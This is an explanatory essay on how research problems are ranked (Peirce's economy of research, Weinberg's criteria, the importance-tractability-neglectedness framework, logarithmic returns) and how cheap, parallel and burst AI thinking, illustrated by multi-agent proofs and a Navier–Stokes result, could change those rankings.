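# How cheap, parallel AI thinking changes which research problems are worth solving

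## How research problems are ranked when thinking is expensive

Research prioritisation means deciding which questions get a limited supply of money, equipment and skilled people. Governments do it when they divide a science budget, and scientists do it when they drop one project for another. Most current methods date from a time when expert reasoning was among the most expensive things research needed. A good physicist took many years to train and could work on only one thing at a time.

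AI models now do a growing share of that reasoning, at a falling price. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) considers a world in which machines do most computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In what DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the "scarcity inversion", hypotheses, software and analysis become plentiful, while experiments, well-supported conclusions and accountable authority stay scarce. Research priorities set when reasoning was expensive could then be in the wrong order, and how wrong would depend on how people ranked them.

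### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Peirce ran the US Coast Survey's pendulum work, which measured gravity at different places. In 1879 he wrote a short "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research", now part of Peirce's *Science and Philosophy*, about how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) thinks the Note could arguably be called the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

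Peirce treated any piece of knowledge as a measurement with a margin of error, and research as whatever shrinks that error. Shrinking it is useful because people waste effort guarding against what they don't know. He defined the "economic urgency" of a problem as the ratio of usefulness to cost for the next small step, and his rule was to work where the urgency is highest. Urgency drops as the work goes on, because the remaining error does less harm and costs more to remove. Peirce wrote that the chemist Wollaston made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, and that a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could no longer match them.

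So researchers shouldn't stay on the best problem forever. Peirce's later *Economy of Research* recommends working on the most rewarding study until it yields no more than starting another would, then working on both until they yield no more than a third would, and so on. A promising new problem gets all the effort until its urgency has fallen to the level of the others.

The Note also has a formula. Under Peirce's assumptions about how errors behave,

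urgency = (h/k) × r⁴ / √(a + r²)

where r is the present error, h is the value of reducing it, k is the unit cost of investigating, and a stands for the uncertainty that would remain even if r were zero. Doubling the value of an answer doubles the urgency, and so does halving the cost. Doubling the *ignorance* multiplies it by somewhere between eight and sixteen, depending on how large a is. Peirce concluded that ignorance counts for much more than cheapness in choosing a problem. That is right for the modest cost differences he had in mind. But cost enters the formula too, and a thousandfold fall in k for one problem would weigh as much as a six- to tenfold difference in ignorance.

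Peirce used these ideas to work out how to divide a fixed total time between swinging a reversible pendulum with its heavy end down and swinging it with its heavy end up. *The Evaluation of Exactitude* gives another example, a survey of the road from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor measured one stretch at great expense to absurd precision, then added it to a stretch whose length a driver had guessed. The money spent on the first stretch was wasted, because the guess limited the accuracy of the total. People would now call the driver's guess a bottleneck, the input whose scarcity holds back everything else.

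Peirce held that the theory applies only to research that aims to find the truth. He thought that research done to win personal distinction has entirely different economics, which the people doing it already understand well enough.

### Weinberg's criteria for scientific choice

Peirce's rule needs a number for the value of an answer, which a government doesn't have when it compares oceanography with particle physics. Alvin Weinberg was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large US government laboratory, when he wrote *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964; first published in 1963). He expected science's demands to reach the limit of what society could afford, so that someone would have to choose between fields with little in common except their source of funding.

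Weinberg proposed two sets of criteria, which Bromley (2003) summarizes in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*. The internal criteria come from within the field and are whether it is ripe for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria come from outside the field and are technological, social and scientific merit. Research has technological merit if it serves a technology society wants. Social merit is vaguer, and Weinberg's example was the help science can give to international cooperation. Scientific merit belongs to the field that "illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines". Specialists can judge the internal criteria among themselves, but they can't use the quality of their own work to settle the external ones.

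Weinberg then graded five fields, in passages quoted at length in *Criteria for scientific choice I II*, a set of reading notes on the Effective Altruism Forum. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and rated nuclear energy highly for its usefulness. He thought the behavioural sciences had able people and mattered to every part of human life, but he doubted that researchers there knew how to attack their main problems. He marked down crewed spaceflight for being remote from human affairs and from the rest of science.

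High-energy physics also scored badly, although Weinberg thought its people were the best and its questions endlessly interesting. It had little bearing on other sciences and, he believed, essentially none on human welfare. He could have accepted those low grades if the field had needed few resources, but its demands were heavy, "not so much in money as in highly qualified people", who could have done more good elsewhere. Molecular biology, at the other end of his list, was also limited by a shortage of trained people rather than money, and the remedy was more graduate students and research fellows.

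Later officials turned this sort of judgement into scores. Allan Bromley, science adviser to the first President Bush, had chaired a survey that ranked about 69 parts of physics, and he reported that ranking makes enemies. He later proposed six questions, each scored from 1 to 10 and added up. He also advised settling the criteria before the priorities, because the criteria last longer. He observed that priorities changed almost at once on 11 September 2001, while the criteria behind them stayed largely valid. A sudden change in the resources that thinking requires might have a similar effect, leaving Weinberg's questions the same but changing many of the scores.

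### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists have a more explicitly numerical tool. Its best-known version is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The aim is to estimate the good that one more dollar, or one more worker, would do. Since nobody can estimate that directly, the method breaks it into three ratios, which *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, writes out:

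- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls "scale", is the good done per % of the problem solved. Tractability, which it calls "solvability", is the % of the problem solved per % increase in resources, and neglectedness is the % increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves good done per extra dollar.

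In a hypothetical example, curing a disease completely would save a million years of healthy life, so solving each 1% of the problem is worth 10,000 years. Doubling the research effort would solve 10% of the problem, so each 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% on average. The world now spends $10 million on it, so an extra dollar increases effort by 0.00001%. That dollar saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 healthy years, so each healthy year costs $100. If the world already spent $1 billion and everything else were the same, each healthy year would cost $10,000.

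80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two more points mean ten times more good per dollar, so the user can add scores instead of multiplying. Its neglectedness table gives $1 million a year the same score as 10 full-time workers, and $100 million the same score as 1,000. In every row, a year of skilled work is equivalent to about $100,000. This round figure is sensible for comparing human organisations, but it also assumes a particular cost of thinking.

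The method's weaknesses are fairly well known. 80,000 Hours itself warns that neglect is a good sign only if other people have neglected the problem for bad reasons, and *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives the factor too much weight. Some problems don't fit the percentages at all. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying hauliers to clear a heap of rubbish from a back yard, where each dollar removes about the same amount however much the owner has already spent. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, since it means predicting work that nobody has done yet. For example, ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about, which counts heavily against working on it now.

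Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued in his 1986 talk "You and Your Research" that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. He said that he and his colleagues had never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success at any of them would have been worth a fortune, but he didn't count them as important problems because nobody had a way to attack them.

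A new instrument or method can make a question important in Hamming's sense without changing the value of its answer. The three-factor formula scores value and tractability separately, so the same event raises the question's tractability. Weinberg would have called the field ripe. All three rankings depend on the tools available at the time and go out of date when those tools change.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

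Tractability needs a number, and for the big questions people often can't say how much work an answer would take even to the nearest factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing in 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, suggested what to assume in that case. Imagine that a problem has some fixed difficulty D. Spend less than D and there is no solution; reach D and the problem is solved. Nobody knows D, only that it probably lies between some low figure x and some high figure y. If every order of magnitude in that range seems about equally likely, then the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

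log(z/x) / log(y/x)

which means that each *doubling* of effort adds the same amount to the chance.

Suppose a problem might take one researcher-year or might take a thousand. A thousand is very nearly ten doublings, so each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Going from one researcher-year to two costs one researcher-year and buys ten points. Going from 500 to 1,000 buys the same ten points and costs 500. (Those are the odds before anyone starts. If 100 researcher-years have gone by with no result, the easy possibilities have dropped out, and the next doubling has about a 30% chance of success.)

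This is what people mean when they say that returns to research are logarithmic. The assumption reflects ignorance about the problem, so someone who knows how the problem works should drop it. It explains why the formula includes neglectedness, because the chance that one more unit of effort will solve the problem is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent. Cotton-Barratt later used the same model to derive the value of extra research and, without intending to, got a product of three terms that match importance, tractability and neglectedness. For nuclear fusion, he assumed $5 billion of annual spending, $1,000 billion of annual benefit and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times what it has so far. This gave about $22 of benefit for each dollar spent, which he offered as a rough first estimate.

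In that derivation, tractability depends on the logarithm of the guessed remaining difficulty, so it varies much less than the difficulty itself. If one problem is certain to be solved within ten times the effort spent so far, and another within a million times, the second is only about six times less tractable. The exceptions are problems that may be impossible and problems that clearly can't be solved soon, such as sending people to other stars.

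Whole fields seem to follow a similar curve. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who noticed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries had come at a steady pace while resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though diminishing returns may not fully explain it. Cotton-Barratt points out that the rule is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field.

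It can also fail for a single problem, when part of the job takes a known amount of work. Suppose a job has an uncertain part that could take any amount of work and a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units. Then the first 999 units have no chance of finishing the job, however clever the people doing it are. A drug that has to go through a trial of fixed length is an example.

### Four kinds of cost

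All of these methods measure cost in a single unit. Peirce often listed the costs of testing an idea as "money, time, energy, thought", according to *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022), but his formula combines them into one variable, k. Cotton-Barratt writes of "resources" and admits that they aren't all alike. Combining different inputs does little harm as long as their prices change roughly together. When one price changes without the others, the methods need to split a project's cost into at least four parts.

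*Thinking* is the reasoning, reading, coding and analysis that a person or a machine can do at a computer without new contact with the physical world. *Data and experiments* require that contact, through instruments, samples, patients or fieldwork. *Elapsed time* is waiting that extra workers can't shorten, such as the time a crop takes to grow. *Institutional effort* is the work of getting permission, review and acceptance from people with the authority to give them. Verifying that an answer is correct can require any of these. A mathematical proof may need only more thinking, while a new medicine needs tests on patients, years of waiting and a regulator's review.

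Peirce's own pendulum work involved all four: thinking, experiments, waiting for equipment and persuading other scientists. In the 1870s two measurements of gravity at Berlin disagreed badly, and he suspected, as a Prussian general did, that the swinging pendulum was rocking its own stand. He worked out mathematically how a flexible stand changes a pendulum's period. His experiments took him to Geneva, Paris and Berlin, and included swinging one pendulum on two supports, one seven times as rigid as the other. He had waited two years for the makers to deliver the apparatus. In September 1875 he told the international committee on geodesy, the science of measuring the earth, that the stand flexed enough to explain the disagreement. A year later one member reported that his own tests left no doubt that the Swiss stand was free of any such motion, and the stand's designer agreed. The Swiss began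 a thorough study only after Peirce sent a full paper the following summer.

A machine that did the mathematics in a minute would have saved Peirce some work, but the makers would still have taken two years and the committee would still have had its doubts. Another problem of the same decade, such as a hard theorem, might have needed only the mathematics. If both problems required less of all four resources by the same factor, their ranking would stay the same. If only the thinking became much easier, the theorem would benefit more than Peirce's problem, and the ranking could change.

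## What cheap, parallel and burst thinking each change

AI has made thinking easier to get in three ways, which people often confuse. A given piece of reasoning costs less every year. Thousands of AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and search) can work in parallel. And whoever controls the computers can run a burst, assigning all those agents to one question for a few days and then moving them to another. A problem may benefit greatly from one of these changes and not at all from the others.

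### The falling price of thinking

Researchers usually measure the price of AI thinking by finding the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, did this for the research group Epoch AI, using five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). According to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never got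 cheaper nearly this fast.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, from April 2024 to November 2025. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. So they multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. They estimated that better algorithms alone, leaving out cheaper chips and stronger competition, cut the price of reaching a given score about threefold each year.

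The two studies used different tests and different years, so the gap between their averages may not mean much. Both found that prices fall fastest for the newest abilities, though neither could measure prices for abilities that no model has yet. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 75-fold a year when a level of performance first appears and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach a level can charge extra until others catch up. A project plan that assumes a single yearly rate will therefore underestimate how fast prices will fall for a new ability and overestimate it for one that has been around for years.

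Spending at the frontier has still gone up. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models on these tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computing a model uses, so each further gain takes a multiple of the previous computing, and people mostly want the newest models even when last year's ability has become very cheap. About half the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran one of its models at full effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year. If a budget grows fourfold while prices fall 13-fold, it buys about fifty times as much thinking of the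 same quality.

A good test score doesn't mean a model can produce finished research. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that finished work also needs retries, checking and a person to sign it off, and that the price of these probably falls much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may account for part of the fall in price.

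Even so, a change of this size reorders problems in the older rankings. In Peirce's formula, urgency is inversely proportional to cost. When the price of thinking falls 13-fold, a theorem whose only cost is thinking becomes 13 times as urgent. A drug study in which thinking is a fifth of the cost becomes only about 1.2 times as urgent, because the other four fifths of its cost don't change.

A 13-fold fall in cost lets the same money buy 3.7 more doublings of effort. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule for problems of unknown difficulty, this adds about 37 percentage points to the chance of solving a problem that might take anything from one researcher-year to a thousand. That holds only if models can do the kind of thinking the problem needs.

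### Many attempts at once

The number of agents, as well as their price, affects how fast an answer can come and whether a long shot is worth trying. The supply of agents is growing quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

One use for so many agents is to have each of them try the whole problem. Suppose every attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

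1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001. A person would be foolish to spend a career on those odds, and Hamming would hardly have called the problem important. But if 10,000 agents each try independently, at least one will very probably succeed.

| Attempts | Chance of success if attempts are independent | Chance of success if there is an even chance that all share a fatal blind spot |
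|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | just under 50% |

The right-hand column is there because agents are rarely independent. Copies of one model have the same training, read the same papers and may all start from the same mistaken prompt. If b is the chance of a shared flaw that makes every attempt fail, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds becomes (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)^k). However many agents run, this can't exceed 1 − b, which is one half when b is one half.

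Suppose the odds are even that all attempts share a blind spot, and 3,000 of them fail. Without a blind spot, 3,000 failures in a row would have only about a 5% chance, so the odds that there is one rise to about 20 to 1. Another 3,000 attempts of the same kind are then close to worthless. The money would be better spent on attempts that differ in some way that matters, such as another model, another method or the opposite conjecture, or on a different problem.

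A success rate averaged over many problems can mislead in the same way. An average of one success in a thousand attempts could mean that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each problem on each try. It could also mean that the model always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the other 999, in which case repeated attempts are useless.

The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise the attempt that worked. Out of 10,000 attempts with p = 0.001, about 10 will be right. If the checker wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand, about 10 wrong answers will also get through, so about half the answers that pass will be wrong. A perfect checker removes this problem, which is one reason mathematics suits the method so well.

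### Dividing the work

The other use for many agents is to split one job among them. How much time this saves depends on how much of the job is serial, meaning that its steps have to follow one another. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to the rule. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N workers share the rest perfectly,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job would take one agent 100 days, and 10 of those days are serial work, ten agents finish it in 19 days and a hundred finish it in just under 11. Ten thousand agents still need a little over 10 days. Adding more agents can't bring the time below 10 days, so the speedup is at most tenfold.

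Extra agents can't shorten serial work, but a faster agent can if that work is thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. If the ten serial days are all reasoning, a buyer might cut them to four, but fast mode wouldn't shorten days spent waiting for cells to grow.

Amdahl's law gives an optimistic estimate of the speedup from parallel work, because it assumes that dividing up the parallel part adds no overhead. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the effect of that overhead. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, and gave every arrangement the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources at once, a team with a coordinator raised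 the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

Records of the runs show why. To make a wall in the game, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team gave one agent the recipe, had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting, the only step that needed doing, to a third. Their messages used up budget that should have gone to the task. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, because there was little left to gain and coordinating still used up budget.

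Teams whose members never talked to each other did especially badly on web research, 35% below a single agent. The final step only joined the agents' outputs together, without comparing them or throwing out the wrong ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that repeated attempts need checking than that they don't help.

Those experiments used 2025 models, and Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases. The equal budgets are a more important limitation here. They allow a clean comparison of ways to organise agents, but someone who runs 10,000 agents on a problem is spending more money as well as dividing it differently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* doesn't measure how much that extra spending helps. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic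 Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains level off or reverse as the number of agents grows, and lists the usual explanations: agents repeat one another, lack variety, and devote more and more effort to coordination.

Some much larger teams have done well since. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

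In August 2026 a team of agents at Anthropic took eleven days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The work took about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic. Three months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how 1,000 agents with a shared database had reproduced the proof. The original team had numbered in the dozens. Anthropic says formalising the theorem took 30 hours with its newer model. The new team was therefore between ten and forty times as large and about nine times as fast, and part of the gain must come from the better model.

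A formal proof is almost ideal for this kind of teamwork. Once the agents have fixed the statement of an intermediate theorem, one of them can prove it while others build on it, and Lean rejects any proof that doesn't hold. The software for the August run kept statements and proofs in separate files for roughly this reason. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different kinds of experiments. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear product, but they struggle when they must work as long-lived colleagues with no clear hierarchy. Much of science is organised in the second way, so results from formal proofs may overstate how well large teams of agents would do in other fields.

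### The Navier–Stokes burst

In September 2026 OpenAI combined cheap, parallel and burst thinking, and chose its problem as it went along. It ended up with a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids and which engineers use for aircraft, weather and blood flow. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether smooth motion could break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

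The official description has four versions. Versions A and B state that a fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it, while C and D state that it can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. This resolves the prize problem as the institute posed it, but doesn't settle whether a fluid can do this without an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the result has no immediate practical consequences because the equations ignore the molecules that make up real fluids.

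According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important questions and some they thought would be easier. The agents worked in groups and could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid's motion stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it breaks down.

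One of the easier questions was whether a fluid can break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents settled the version with no outside force in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff running them. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution to start from, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. They encouraged groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.

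The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached a proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch. If the Euler group started at the beginning, the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes took less than 40 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it. By Amdahl's law, if nothing could have shortened those 17 hours, even an instant proof would have made the whole job only about six times faster.

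The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages while resolving Navier–Stokes. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message, so they seem to have worked far more than they communicated. Across all the problems they wrote about 300 billion tokens. More than half of the output therefore went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and that work was part of what it took to find out which problem to concentrate on.

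Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The programmer Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million at the same price. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run, and neither figure includes the cost of training it. $6.5 million would pay for 65 researcher-years at 80,000 Hours' round figure of $100,000 for a year of skilled work. That sum is also several times the prize, which OpenAI says it won't claim.

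### Earlier ideas and the dispute over credit

The burst built on earlier work. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a breakdown of the Euler equations inside a cylinder, and computer-assisted methods like theirs came to dominate the field. Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in a 2021 doctoral dissertation supervised by Diego Córdoba. Their technique builds an endless sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combines them into a new solution that breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba are the heroes of the story.

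Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year extending the same approach with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They announced it in a paper twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster called the paper "AI slop" and apologised for it, because they had rushed it out after word of their progress leaked.

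Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI solved the unforced Euler problem with quite different methods from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had picked up the direction from news of their work, and whether the drafts they had put into Codex could have played a part. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to keep Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge works for a competitor.

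OpenAI denies using their work. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that now that the company can see the pair's work, the approaches appear to be different. He also said that OpenAI started the effort because it was curious whether its own model could do what a rival's reportedly had. The published accounts don't establish whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's.

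The rumour's effect on OpenAI's priorities is much clearer. News that someone has solved a hard problem is evidence that existing tools can solve it, so it lowers the estimated chance of a fatal blind spot even before anyone has seen the proof. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for others to set agents looking for it. This rumour was wrong in its details, since Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't resolved a Millennium problem, but it still set off millions of dollars of spending within days.

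The rumour also matters for judging what the money achieved. Buckmaster and Alpöge already had what they believed was a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, though they hadn't verified it. If they or others would have reached the full result within months, the burst only brought the answer forward by those months. Finishing something that others have nearly finished can be an impressive demonstration but a poor use of a research budget.

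### What a burst can do that a standing budget can't

A standing research budget pays more or less the same people to work on more or less the same subjects for years. $6.5 million would pay 65 mathematicians for a year, or 13 for five years. In practice, nobody could use it to hire several thousand for four days, or to move people from number theory to useful work on fluids within two days. Training more graduate students, as Weinberg recommended for molecular biology, takes years, while OpenAI needed only a new prompt to put its AI to work on a different subject.

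Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule suggests that concentrating more effort on one problem is not always better. Suppose many equally valuable problems have each had one unit of effort. Raising one of them to 10,000 units doubles the effort on it about 13 times. Spreading the same 9,999 extra units over 9,999 problems doubles the effort on each of them once, for a total of 9,999 doublings. By this rule, the burst would be justified only if the one problem were worth at least about 750 times as much as each of the others.

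So before a team commits to a burst, it needs some reason to think that the problem is now unlike the rest. The reason is usually new evidence about how hard the problem is, which agents can gather with little effort by sampling many problems first. Suppose one of ten problems is ripe, but nobody knows which. The ripe one will take 100 units of effort, and spending 5 units on any problem reveals whether it is the one. A team that can move its effort spends 50 units testing all ten and another 95 finishing the ripe one, for a total of 145. If ten separate groups split the same budget evenly, each has 14.5 units, which is too little to solve even the ripe problem.

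For OpenAI, the Euler question served the same purpose as those first 50 units. Peirce's rule of working on whatever is most urgent depends on being able to move effort freely. People with laboratories, students and reputations in one field can't follow it very closely, but a pool of agents can follow it from day to day if someone watches the results and is willing to take resources away from nine problems out of ten.

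A burst also suits questions with a deadline. When an outbreak starts or a regulator has to decide within a week, an analysis may be very valuable if it arrives in four days but worthless if it arrives in a year. A standing budget can keep experts on call, but only in subjects where its planners expected trouble.

Standing budgets still have some advantages over bursts. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent years on an approach that most of their field ignored, and without that work the agents might have had to search much longer. The unforced Euler result suggests that agents can find their own routes, so they may not always need such help. But a sponsor who paid only for bursts would rely on someone else to support unfashionable ideas in the years before they look promising.

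For some problems a burst adds nothing. If one long chain of reasoning leads to the answer and each step depends on the last, 9,999 of the 10,000 agents will be idle or in the way, as the Minecraft teams were. If a single agent can already do the work reliably, the rest are a waste of money. If the published data contain an error that reading can't reveal, every agent will build on it, and adding agents will only make the wrong conclusion look better supported. If no one can tell a good answer from a bad one, a burst leaves people with a large pile of candidates to sort through. And many questions take years of observation. Agents could analyse two decades of insect counts in an afternoon, but only if someone has counted the insects every spring.

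## How far more thinking can speed up research

Most research requires experiments, data and permission as well as thinking, so anyone ranking projects needs to know how much faster each would go if only the thinking improved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called this the "marginal returns to intelligence" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output that comes from adding a little more of one input while the others stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei thought people should get used to asking how much more intelligence would help in the same way.

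Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks how much it could do would vary by field, because five things can limit what intelligence achieves. He disagrees both with people who expect it to transform the world within days and with those who expect a shortage of data and social obstacles to leave it with little to do.

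Several things limit how far more thinking can speed up research. Experiments take time, because cells grow at their own rate and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People also constrain research through laws, rules for clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Nobody can get round physical limits such as the speed of light.

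Someone with a research budget can get around some of these limits. They can buy data and sometimes permission, and they can wait for slow experiments. But no amount of money or AI thinking will make it possible to forecast a chaotic system far ahead, so cheaper thinking shouldn't make that problem a higher priority for anyone.

### Research as a set of tasks

Amodei's list has no numbers, but *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, presents a model that can produce some. Jones treats a piece of research as a set of tasks that all contribute to one outcome, which can be as narrow as the shape of a protein or as broad as human longevity. For a cancer drug, the tasks include finding the mutation responsible, working out the structure of the protein it affects, finding a compound that interferes with that protein,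 and testing the compound on cells, animals and people.

In the model, people can do every task, and machines can do some of them. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar than a person would. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much low productivity at one task holds back the rest. Jones represents the strength of these bottlenecks with the number theta (θ).

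Theta determines which kind of average combines the outputs of a project's tasks. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, with an output of 1 on one and 100 on the other. The ordinary average is 50.5, so a high output on one task makes up for a low output on the other. The geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 100, is only 10. The harmonic mean is just under 2. It is the right average for speeds over equal distances. A driver who covers half a journey at 30 miles an hour and the other half instantly averages only 60 miles an hour. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean of this kind.

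All of these are examples of the generalised mean, which raises each number to the power θ, takes the ordinary average, and then undoes the power. For n equally important tasks with outputs r₁ to rₙ, the rate of progress is proportional to

((r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n)^(1/θ)

This is the ordinary average when θ is 1, approaches the geometric mean as θ approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when θ is −1. As θ approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest number in the list. Whenever θ is below zero, even unlimited improvement at some tasks can't raise the result above a limit set by the others.

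The laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks in whatever way makes progress fastest. So when machines get better at their tasks, the laboratory moves money to the tasks they can't do.

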